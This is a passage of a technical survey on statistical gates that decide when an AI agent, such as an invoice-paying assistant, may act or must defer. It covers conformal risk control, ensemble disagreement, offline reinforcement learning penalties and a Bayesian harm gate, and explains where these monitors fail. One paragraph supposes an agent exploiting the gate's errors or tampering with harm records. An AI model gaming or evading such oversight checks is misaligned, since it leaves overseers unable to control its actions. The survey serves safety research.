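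The method requires a safe policy whose true risk is already within the budget. For a very small budget, showing this could take as many cases as certifying a gate. The method also requires the probability of each action under both policies. These probabilities can be hard to obtain for a language-model agent, since many different texts can lead to the same payment. Every action possible under one policy must be possible under the other, and the mix of situations must stay stable. If the company takes on new suppliers at the same time, the guarantee no longer holds.

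The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute. In the experiments, Prinster and colleagues treated all past policies as a single mixture and used samples to estimate the largest possible weight of the next case. The results support this approximation for these tasks, but there is no proof that it is valid.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods avoid modelling the shift. They make the system more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to prediction sets. At step t, the method builds a set with a working risk budget α(t), and once the right answer is known it updates the budget:

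α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the long-run target and γ is the step size. The term err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working budget by 0.9 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.1, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses in T cases is αT + (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ. The working budget cannot fall below −γ, because at zero or below the method keeps every answer and cannot miss. The number of misses is therefore at most αT + (α(1) + γ)/γ. In the example, if the working budget also starts at 10%, this limit is 0.1T + 11, or 111 misses in 1,000 cases. The argument does not use probability, so the limit holds even if someone picks the invoices to cause errors.

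The limit is weaker over short periods. The first 12 sets could all miss before the working budget reached zero. A larger step shortens such a run but makes the method less steady. With γ = 0.1, the limit is two more misses than the target rate allows, but a single miss cuts the working budget from 10% to 1%. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also describes how small steps adapt slowly and large ones can make coverage oscillate.

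Gibbs and Candès also had a result for shorter periods, but it assumed that the amount of shift was known, that the data followed a particular statistical model and that the prediction model never changed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three assumptions with a method that adapts to the amount of shift.

As with ordinary coverage, prediction sets can meet the target without being useful. A method could reach 90% coverage on any data by including every possible answer in nine sets out of ten and leaving the tenth empty.

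### Adjusting decisions directly

*Conformal Decision Theory* applies the same kind of update to a setting that controls how boldly a system acts, λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t)),

where ε is the target for the average loss, η is the step size and losses are between 0 and 1. For a payment gate, λ can be the threshold itself. The guarantee requires a safe setting: if λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be no higher than the target. The average loss after t steps is then at most

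ε + ((λ(1) − λ(safe))/η + K)/t.

Physical systems need the K steps because a robot may take several seconds to move out of the way. A gate can become safe in one step by deferring everything, so its K is 1. Suppose its scores are always above zero, which makes its safe threshold 0. If its threshold starts at 0.20, the target is 5% and η is 0.01, the gate can run at most 0.05 × 1,000 + 21 = 71 harmful payments in 1,000 proposals.

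The paper reports tests of the method in three simulations. In one, a robot crossed a busy area while people moved as they had in real drone footage. The controller adjusted how much the robot's planner valued distance from people, with a target of 2 metres on average. At the three largest step sizes, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the smallest, it adapted too slowly and collided with someone. A planner that treated adaptive prediction sets as areas to avoid took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every step size tested, partly because large sets left the robot standing still while people walked into it.

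Even in runs without collisions, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person, because a target for average distance allows some encounters to be much closer. The test used a single video, and the people in it could not react to the robot.

In the second simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt, and the controller set the belt's speed. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the average share of failed grasps stayed within the 5% target. Two standard learning algorithms exceeded that target. The third simulation covered five years of hourly stock trading, with trading losses limited to 25% a year. The controller stayed within the limit whether the forecast of returns was good or bad, but a strategy that always followed the forecast exceeded it.

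### Online methods as gates

An online gate adjusts its threshold only after harm has happened. If suppliers complain about wrong payments after two weeks, a company with 1,000 invoices a month will process about 500 more before the first complaint affects the threshold. The limits above are based on feedback arriving before the next decision, so a delay allows additional errors.

Adaptive conformal inference needs the right answer in every case, but the bookkeeper supplies it only for deferred invoices. The company may hear nothing about completed payments, and counting these as correct by default would loosen the gate. The bookkeeper could check a random tenth of completed payments and count each error ten times, although this makes the threshold fluctuate more. If the system instead stops when it defers, nobody learns whether the deferred actions would have been harmless, so the company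 cannot tell whether its gate is too strict.

An online gate can also let a harmful payment through because it has not run one recently. In the example with a 5% target, each deferred payment has a loss of zero, so the threshold rises by 0.0005. Suppose a fault makes every proposal harmful. After a harmful payment the threshold falls by 0.0095, but 19 deferrals bring it back up, and the gate may then let another harmful payment through. The long-run rate of harm per proposal stays at about 5%, even though every payment the gate runs is harmful. A fixed ceiling on the threshold preserves the guarantee, and it also prevents this cycle if all the harmful proposals score above the ceiling.

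A low long-run rate of harmful actions is not enough when the harm can't be undone. If an agent's first action deletes the customer database, 19 harmless actions afterwards bring the rate down to 5% but don't restore the database. The company has to set the gate for irreversible actions before the agent starts work, or have a person approve each one.

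## What ensemble disagreement can and cannot prove

A company can compute ensemble disagreement for every new invoice, even if nobody ever checks the payment. But disagreement can only prove that some model is wrong. The models could all be wrong even when they agree, so proving that any of them is right requires an assumption about the models or the data.

### Building an ensemble and measuring its spread

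The members of an ensemble have to differ in some way. Engineers can start the same network from different random values, present the training data in different orders, train on different samples of the data or use different architectures. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so some ensembles share most of a network and vary only its last layer. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network several times, switching off different random parts each time.

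For numerical predictions, the usual measure of spread is the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. If five networks estimate a shipping cost at €228, €234, €240, €246 and €252, the standard deviation is about €9.50.

When an ensemble predicts classes, a common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is zero when a distribution puts all its probability on one answer and highest when all answers are equally probable. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), measured in nats.

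Suppose one ensemble member gives Meridian Print and Meridian Paper probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.33, so the difference is 0.37 nats. If both members instead give (0.5, 0.5), the average and both members have an entropy of 0.69, so the difference is zero. Many researchers read the difference as epistemic uncertainty and the average of the individual entropies as aleatoric uncertainty. A gate that used only the difference would let an invoice through in the second case, although each member's uncertainty is at its maximum.

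*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) describes a problem with this split. The average of a small ensemble may not resemble any member's output. For example, two members that confidently predict opposite classes can average to (0.5, 0.5). An alternative is to compare the members' distributions in pairs, but that takes 20 comparisons for five members and 9,900 for a hundred.

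A gate may only need to check whether the leading answer is clearly ahead. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, divides the gap between the two highest average probabilities by the sum of their standard deviations. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.30 and the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.08, the ratio is 1.7. But averages of 0.36 and 0.34 with standard deviations of 0.005 give a ratio of 2, even though the two answers are almost equally probable. The paper's final score therefore also uses the leading probability. A higher score means more uncertainty, and the first case scores 0.51 and the second 0.69.

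### Disagreement proves error, but agreement does not prove accuracy

Suppose models A and B each name one supplier for every invoice, and every invoice has exactly one right supplier. Whenever A and B differ, at least one of them is wrong. The share of invoices on which they differ therefore cannot exceed the share on which A is wrong plus the share on which B is wrong:

disagreement rate ≤ error rate of A + error rate of B.

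If two models differ on 120 of 1,000 invoices, they have made at least 120 errors between them, so their average error rate is at least 6%. This holds for any two models and any set of invoices, and doesn't require exchangeability. The same reasoning applies to a single invoice. If three of five networks pick Meridian Print and two pick Meridian Paper, at least two networks are wrong. But the majority may still be right, so a gate that defers this invoice may be holding back a correct payment.

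Ensemble disagreement gives a lower bound on the error rate but no upper bound. Two copies of the same model never disagree, whether they are wrong on 1% of invoices or on all of them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that two models with the same error rate can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate.

Long training can also make ensemble members nearly identical, as Gillis and colleagues found in some experiments with last-layer ensembles. In one example with 100 members, the variance between them fell almost to zero. A gate would count this as strong agreement, although the 100 members provided little more information than one would.

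Suppose a gate pays an invoice only when three models agree, and each model is wrong on 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of invoices. The gate pays about 73% of invoices, and at most 0.14% of its payments are wrong. If the models make the same errors, the gate pays every invoice, and 10% of its payments are wrong.

Even a small overlap in errors limits how much adding models helps. Suppose all models get the same 2% of invoices wrong in the same way, and their remaining errors are independent. Three models are then all wrong on 2.05% of invoices, and ten models on 2.00%.

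The company also can't tell from a low disagreement rate whether its models are accurate or make the same errors. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of invoices, with independent errors, would disagree on at least 18%. If they disagree on only 5%, they may be wrong less often than 10%, or they may share many of their errors, and someone has to check the answers to find out.

### The same asymmetry for numerical predictions

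In 1995, Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an exact relation between spread and squared error. For any single case,

squared error of the average prediction = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

It follows from expanding the squares, because the members' deviations from their own average add up to zero.

Suppose three networks estimate a shipping cost at €220, €240 and €260, and the true cost is €250. The networks' squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 367. The estimates' squared distances from their €240 average are 400, 0 and 400, which average 267. The two averages differ by 100, the square of the €10 error in the average estimate.

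Since a square cannot be negative, the spread is again a lower bound on error, in this case the members' average squared error. If the true cost had been €340, the spread would still be 267, but the average prediction would be wrong by €100. The relation also explains why ensembles are useful apart from gating, since the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error.

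### Upper bounds from a calibrated ensemble

The company can put an upper bound on model A's error rate by comparing A with a model B whose error rate is known. A can be wrong only if it differs from B or B is wrong too, so A's error rate is at most the disagreement rate plus B's error rate. If they differ on 12% of invoices and B is wrong on 4%, A is wrong on between 8% and 16%. But the 4% has to apply to the same kind of invoices, and the company can only learn it from labeled invoices.

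Jiang and colleagues found that the rate at which two neural networks disagree on new images is often close to the error rate of each. This held even when the networks were trained on the same images and differed only in their random starting values or the order of the data. In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that differed only in data order were wrong on 33.5% of images and disagreed on 30.2%. Networks trained on separate data were wrong on 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

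If an ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two of its networks disagree provably equals the rate at which a single network is wrong, on average over training runs. Suppose the networks classify invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and take all the invoices that 80% of them would call genuine and 20% fraudulent. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an invoice with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Because the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these invoices are genuine. A randomly chosen network is wrong on 20% of the genuine ones and 80% of the fraudulent ones, so its error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. The same argument works for every other split of votes, so the two rates are also equal over all invoices.

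This equality holds for the overall error rate. For individual images, disagreement was often higher or lower than the error rate, and the differences cancelled out. A company could use the result to estimate how many of next month's payments will be wrong, but not which ones.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the argument is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the objection, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when new data resemble the training data.

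Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested their calibration on new images from the same collection and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds images from another source. On both, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. This supports using disagreement to rank cases, but the calibration theorem does not explain the relationship.

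### Searching for a model that disagrees

Ensemble members trained in the same way may agree only because nothing in their training made them differ. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train a second model, the critic, to match the original classifier on old data and contradict it as often as possible on new, unlabelled data. The disagreement discrepancy is the two models' disagreement rate on the new data minus their rate on the old data.

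The classifier's error rate on new data is its error rate on old data plus its discrepancy with the true answers. Nobody knows that discrepancy, so the method assumes that the critic's is at least as large. The bound is then

error on new data ≤ error on old data + critic's discrepancy + an allowance for sampling.

Suppose the assistant is wrong on 5% of old invoices, and the critic contradicts it on 1% of old invoices and 12% of new ones. The bound on the assistant's error rate on new invoices is then 5% + (12% − 1%) = 16%, plus the allowance for sampling error. For 99% confidence, the allowance is about 15 percentage points with 500 old and 500 new invoices, and about 5 points with 5,000 of each.

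The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to find the worst case, which the true answers are unlikely to match. But the critic is a simple model, and it might be unable to represent the real relationship between invoices and suppliers. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that if no reasonably simple alternative both fits the old labels and contradicts the classifier on new data, it is more likely that the classifier is accurate than that the truth is very complicated.

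The method was tested on 11 image collections with many kinds of distribution shift. With a critic that used only the classifier's final outputs, the bound on the classifier's error held in 98.9% of tests. With a critic that used more of the network's internal features, the bound held every time but was looser, exceeding the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Four existing methods gave closer estimates, but these were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of tests.

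These figures leave out classifiers trained to make old and new data look alike internally. That training also makes it harder for a critic to treat the two differently. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore expected the method to be less reliable for these classifiers, and the bound based on final outputs held in only 75% of tests on them. Like the calibration result, the bound covers the average error over a batch, so a company could use it to decide whether to keep its gate running after a change in suppliers, but not to approve a particular payment.

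### Avoiding uncertain actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible using only old records, without trying anything in the real world. One approach trains a model on the records to predict what each action leads to, then trains the policy inside that model. The policy may then learn actions that seem to earn high reward only because the model is wrong about them. Two methods from 2020 use an ensemble of such models to discourage this.

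MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOPO*, subtracts a penalty from the reward for action a in situation s:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The estimate is "admissible" if it is at least as large as the model's true error for every situation and action. If u is admissible and λ is large enough, the policy's total reward in the real world is at least its total penalised reward in the model.

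*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) treats an action as known if the model's error is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. An unknown action ends the episode in a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. In practice, *MOReL* counts an action as unknown if the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it.

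Both rules operate during training, inside the model. The policy learns to avoid actions on which the members disagree, but nothing stops it from taking one later in the real world. Yu and colleagues suggest that a penalty has an advantage over a halt because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

The guarantees weaken quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose each reward is between −1 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, so total reward ranges from −100 to 100. If the model's error for known actions can be as large as 1% (in total variation distance), MOReL's theorem guarantees only that the total reward in the model exceeds the real total by at most 198, almost the entire range. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the effective horizon falls from about a hundred steps to ten, and the limit falls to 1.8 out of a range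 of 20.

Nothing guarantees that the ensemble's estimate is admissible, either. Yu and colleagues say that their implementation estimates the error with heuristics. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO originally tried only one heuristic, the largest randomness that any member predicts. This doesn't measure disagreement, since members can predict very different outcomes while each predicts little randomness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that later methods in this style typically use disagreement.

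Distance from the recorded data is not a reliable substitute either. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the model's error does not necessarily grow as the policy moves away from the data. A poor penalty can also make the policy perform worse than the people it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the records contain expert decisions.

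If one model in an ensemble were correct, no member could be further from the truth than the largest distance between any two members. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a version of MOReL that uses the largest disagreement between any two models in a chosen class that are consistent with the data. A practical ensemble contains only a handful of those models, and usually none of them is exactly right.

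### Using the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bases a gate on an AI system's actions on the assumption that one of the candidate theories is true. It compares the candidates to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the other members can pull the result below the true probability. If it uses the highest estimate, the result cannot be too low, because the correct member's estimate is among those considered.

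The method uses the highest harm estimate among plausible theories only, because otherwise a single far-fetched theory could block every action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior weight according to how well the theory predicts the data. The method ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

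Suppose three theories about a supplier's change of bank details have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and put the chance that the payment causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is about 1.5%, so a gate with a 5% limit would allow the payment. With α = 0.01, the method keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate, 60%, and defers.

The guarantee applies if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. For example, if that weight is 0.25 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0125. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the set at every step, so the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The data need not be independent, and the agent's actions can influence them. If the true theory was not on the list, the guarantee fails however much data arrives.

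Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The average reward of each lever depended on a hidden string of ten bits, with all 1,024 possible strings equally likely at the start. The machine exploded if a reward was too high. Each of 10,000 episodes allowed up to 25 pulls, and the gate blocked any lever whose estimated chance of explosion was above a limit.

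With α near zero, the gate blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a gate that used the average estimate. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024 here, or about 0.00005.

Even a gate that used the true probabilities let many episodes end in an explosion when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per action, because that risk can build up to 93% over 25 pulls.

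The method is hard to use in practice. Computing the weights and finding the most cautious theory are hard for realistic models, and a neural network that approximates them will make errors. An agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors. As long as the records of harm are accurate, data also cannot distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about recorded harm. A small α keeps both theories in the set, so the gate could block a first attempt to tamper with the records, but only if the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful.

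### Calibrating the ensemble's spread

The most practical way to get a guarantee from an ensemble is to calibrate it on labelled cases. In the earlier shipping example, the company did this by dividing each past error by the ensemble's standard deviation. Conformal prediction supplied the guarantee, and the ensemble made the intervals vary in width.

Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) tested conformal prediction combined with ensemble disagreement in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*. Before radiotherapy, specialists plan how much radiation each part of the body should receive. The researchers trained 16 networks on the scans and plans of 200 patients with head and neck cancer. The networks' average output was the predicted dose for each voxel, a small cube of the scan, and the standard deviation of their outputs measured how much they disagreed.

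Voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with voxels from another, so each patient contributed one score to the calibration. The researchers divided each voxel's error by the spread, then used either the patient's largest value or the 90th percentile as the score. With a 10% risk budget, using the largest value guarantees that the interval contains the planned dose in every voxel for at least 90% of new patients, while using the 90th percentile guarantees this in at least 90% of voxels for at least 90% of new patients.

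The study split 100 further patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, using 25 random splits. Average coverage was 90% or 91% for all the versions below, which used one threshold for the whole body. The last three columns give the typical interval width in grays, the unit of radiation dose.

| Voxels to cover in each patient | Scaled by ensemble spread | Organs at risk | Tumour targets | Rest of body |
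|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| All | No | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| All | Yes | 80.0 | 50.4 | 69.0 |

When the intervals had to cover 90% of the voxels, the ensemble made them narrower everywhere and halved their width in the tumour targets. When they had to cover every voxel, it made them wider. The researchers attribute this to voxels with a large error and a small spread, because one such voxel gives the whole patient an extreme score. The threshold then rises to cover these voxels, which widens every other interval. In the organs at risk, the typical interval reached 80 grays, the full range of doses allowed, so it carried no information.

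A separate threshold for each region achieved some of the same gains without the ensemble. For 90% of voxels, it reduced the width in the tumour targets to 8.6 grays, and adding the ensemble only lowered this to 8.1. In the rest of the body, which is larger and more varied, the ensemble reduced the width more, from 19.2 to 12.6 grays.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the intervals could help flag cases for review, but they did not test a gate, and they warn that the intervals may be too wide for clinical use. Their study also shows a case where the lower bound on error does not apply, because more than one answer can be right. A specialist may spare either of a patient's two parotid glands at the expense of the other. Two models that choose different glands disagree, yet both plans may be acceptable. Intervals wide enough to include both plans also include a plan that gives both glands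 a high dose.

Scaling the interval by the ensemble's spread has another drawback for a gate. When the members share a mistake, the interval is narrow and misses the true value, and a gate may be most likely to allow action when the interval is narrow. The coverage guarantee can hold even if most of the misses are in cases that the gate lets through.

Instead of relying on intervals, the company can use disagreement as the gate's score and calibrate on harm, as in conformal risk control. Mistakes that the ensemble members share are then counted when the threshold is set, provided they appear among the labelled proposals. In the earlier example with 199 proposals, the rule allowed nine harmful executions. If the members agreed completely on ten harmful proposals, even the strictest threshold would execute all ten, so the gate would have to defer every proposal.

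## Experiments on ensembles as gates

Shared mistakes limit how much work a disagreement gate can save, and a single model's probabilities take much less compute than an ensemble. Researchers have tested whether ensembles find errors better than scores that need less compute, and how often different models fail on the same inputs.

### Ensembles on shifted data

Much of the evidence for ensembles comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison of methods on shifted data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, dropout, several Bayesian methods and temperature scaling, which rescales a network's probabilities to match its accuracy on held-out data.

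Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its probabilities became much less reliable as distortion increased. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, but ensembles deteriorated least. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. Ensembles also did best on newsgroup posts and in most tests on advertising data. On handwritten digits a Bayesian method did better, and most methods were confidently wrong about images that were not digits.

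These results do not show that disagreement was the reason, because a ten-network ensemble is also a bigger model than one network, and bigger models tend to be more accurate. To test whether size explained the results, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks, which did not help on medium or strong distortions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined the question in more detail in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and reached a different answer.

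Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into its members' average uncertainty and their disagreement. Disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, but so was each network's own uncertainty. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks had equal uncertainty, average disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what a single network's probabilities already gave.

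In another comparison, an ensemble of four small networks performed about as well as one larger network. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Across more than 200 image classifiers, ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single networks that matched them on familiar data.

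The two studies are compatible, because doubling the filters in a network does not necessarily make it as good as a ten-member ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. Apart from these practical advantages, they found no reason to prefer an ensemble to an equally good single network.

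Large pretrained models have since made ensembles less attractive. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that engineers now commonly adapt one large model to their task, and training and running several copies of it can be too expensive. The copies also tend to be too similar for combining them to help much. A company that fine-tuned the same language model five times to read its invoices could face both problems.

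### Different scores, nearly the same decisions

A gate uses a score only to decide which cases the system acts on, so two scores can differ in measured quality and still lead to the same actions. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven scores for a model that recognises human activities from sensor recordings. Four came from a single network's probabilities, two from running a network 30 times with dropout, and one from an ensemble of three networks. The researchers set the thresholds so that the system acted on the same share of cases with every score.

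On EGO4D, a collection of first-person video with seven activities, the other six scores led to the same decision as the single network's entropy in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. The ensemble's score, which was also entropy, matched most often, at 99.5%. Ensemble entropy mixes disagreement between the members with each member's own uncertainty. The variance between dropout runs, the score closest to pure disagreement, matched in 99.2% of cases.

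None of the scores was especially good at finding errors. A randomly chosen error scored higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction 65% to 67% of the time, depending on the score. If a strict threshold had let the system act only on the 10% of cases where the model was most confident, 19.9% of its actions would still have been wrong, compared with 36.5% if it had acted on every case. Switching from entropy to another single-network score changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

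Gaus and colleagues then connected the model to a simulated robot that had to steer left, right or straight ahead through a narrow passage. They calibrated thresholds so that the robot would act on between 50% and 90% of cases. The collision rate rose from 0.072 at the strictest threshold to 0.352 at the loosest, and the average cost rose from 1.52 to 3.73. They also compared four scores, not including the ensemble, with the share of cases acted on fixed at about 40%, and found very similar collision rates.

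The simulation was deliberately crude. It assigned the seven activities to three steering directions by number, so the robot's steering had no meaningful link to the activity the model recognised. Collisions and costs rose substantially when the robot drove straight ahead after deferring instead of waiting, although the comparison between the scores stayed much the same.

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with a deferral. If it is no worse, the gate might as well let every action through. When Gaus and colleagues counted a wrong action as 20 times as bad as a deferral, the best threshold for entropy was 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1.

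Before tuning a threshold, engineers need to know whether the score ranks errors consistently. The study trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data to produce models of varying accuracy. The scores ranked errors consistently only above about 33% accuracy on one data set, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on a third. These figures are too far apart to give a general rule, so a company would have to run a similar test on its own model. Passing that test may not be enough to ensure that gating reduces errors. On the first data set, the full model was 46% accurate, yet gating did not reduce its error rate when half the frames were missing.

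The missing-frame result for EGO4D is harder to interpret. Gating reportedly cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%, with a threshold meant to let through 80% of undamaged cases. But even the most confident tenth of undamaged cases had an error rate of 19.9%. The 11.5% may be errors as a share of all cases, including those the gate deferred, rather than the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases it let through.

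Unfamiliar activities were a more serious problem. The researchers left a fifth of the activities out of training and tested whether the entropy of the network's predictions could pick them out. An unfamiliar activity had higher entropy than a familiar one only 35% of the time on EGO4D, and 42% and 49% of the time on the other two data sets, all below the 50% expected by chance. On EGO4D, the network gave its top answer an average probability of 74% for unfamiliar activities and 66% for familiar ones, probably because the new activities resembled ones it knew. When the researchers left out the rarest activities instead, the EGO4D rate rose from 35% to 67%. All these tests used a single network's probabilities, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have done better.

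### When the physics changes

A robot may plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. If several models disagree about a plan, the robot can reject it. *MOReL* and *MOPO* use disagreement in a similar way during training. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement between world models can also be used to detect a change in the physical world.

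A simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block across a surface. Three predictors shared one fixed image encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Each predictor used the last three encoded images and the robot's action to predict the next encoded image. A separate small network estimated the block's position from the encoding, so the researchers could compare the predictors' disagreement with the distance between the block's predicted and actual positions.

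In familiar conditions, disagreement was fairly informative one step ahead, with a rank correlation with physical error of 0.56, where 1 would mean that it ranked all cases correctly and 0 that its ranking carried no information. But a planner has to look further ahead, feeding each prediction back into the model to get the next. By step 15 of such a sequence, the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

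Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through each of 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run without the change. The models again predicted one step ahead from real images, so their inputs could reflect the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became. Observed prediction error is the difference between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the actual next image.

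| Change | Physical error | Disagreement | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Unexpected shove | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions got much worse while disagreement among the models fell. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones, so a gate based on disagreement would have let the system act slightly more often. For the shove, the table gives disagreement at the moment before the displaced block appeared in the models' input, so it could not yet have changed. Two steps later, when the displaced block was in the input, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level.

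The image encoder was not the main cause, since a simple classifier could use the encoded images to tell slippery runs from normal ones, scoring a slippery run higher than a normal one 77% of the time. The researchers then replaced the two earlier images in each input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with ones from another run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier images but almost entirely ignored the block's motion between them.

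Training did little to teach the three predictors that a block can keep sliding after a push. The friction was always the same, and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict what came next. On a slippery floor the block does keep sliding, but none of the predictors used the evidence of this, so it could not make them disagree. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem unless its members could infer the physics from how objects respond. They have not yet tested such a design.

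Observed prediction error was a much better warning sign than disagreement, setting off an alarm in 85% of the runs with a strong shove, compared with 6%. Prediction error can be measured only after the robot acts, so it can be used to stop a task that has started to go wrong but not to screen the first action.

The ensemble in this study had only three members. They were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on, and their prediction errors were about twice as large. Longer training could change how much they disagree and how often an alarm goes off. But the fully trained published model also ignored the block's motion, which suggests that a lack of training was not the cause. The study covered only one task and one kind of world model.

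Other experiments also found that disagreement predicts error best close to the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors with a shared image encoder on a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions from a policy trained on the task and 0.027 for random actions. The error was measured in the encoder's outputs, not in physical units.

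One possible remedy is to add a penalty for cases far from the training data. In Vakalis's tests, an equal mix of disagreement and such a penalty ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone on the models used to develop the mix. On two other kinds of world model, it did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.756 against 0.776 and 0.388 against 0.417. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement as the default and advises engineers to retest any added penalty on each new kind of model.

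Disagreement can also fall while prediction errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a system that learns by practising inside its own predictions. They ran 50-step predictions on four simulated movement tasks and used an ensemble of five to measure disagreement. From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

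Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictions drift towards familiar situations, where the ensemble members agree, even though the real robot would be somewhere else. Their evidence comes mainly from visual maps of the predictions, and they describe the observation as not yet definitive. Khan and Šiljak did not find this pattern in their own type of model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps but separated good predictions from bad ones poorly.

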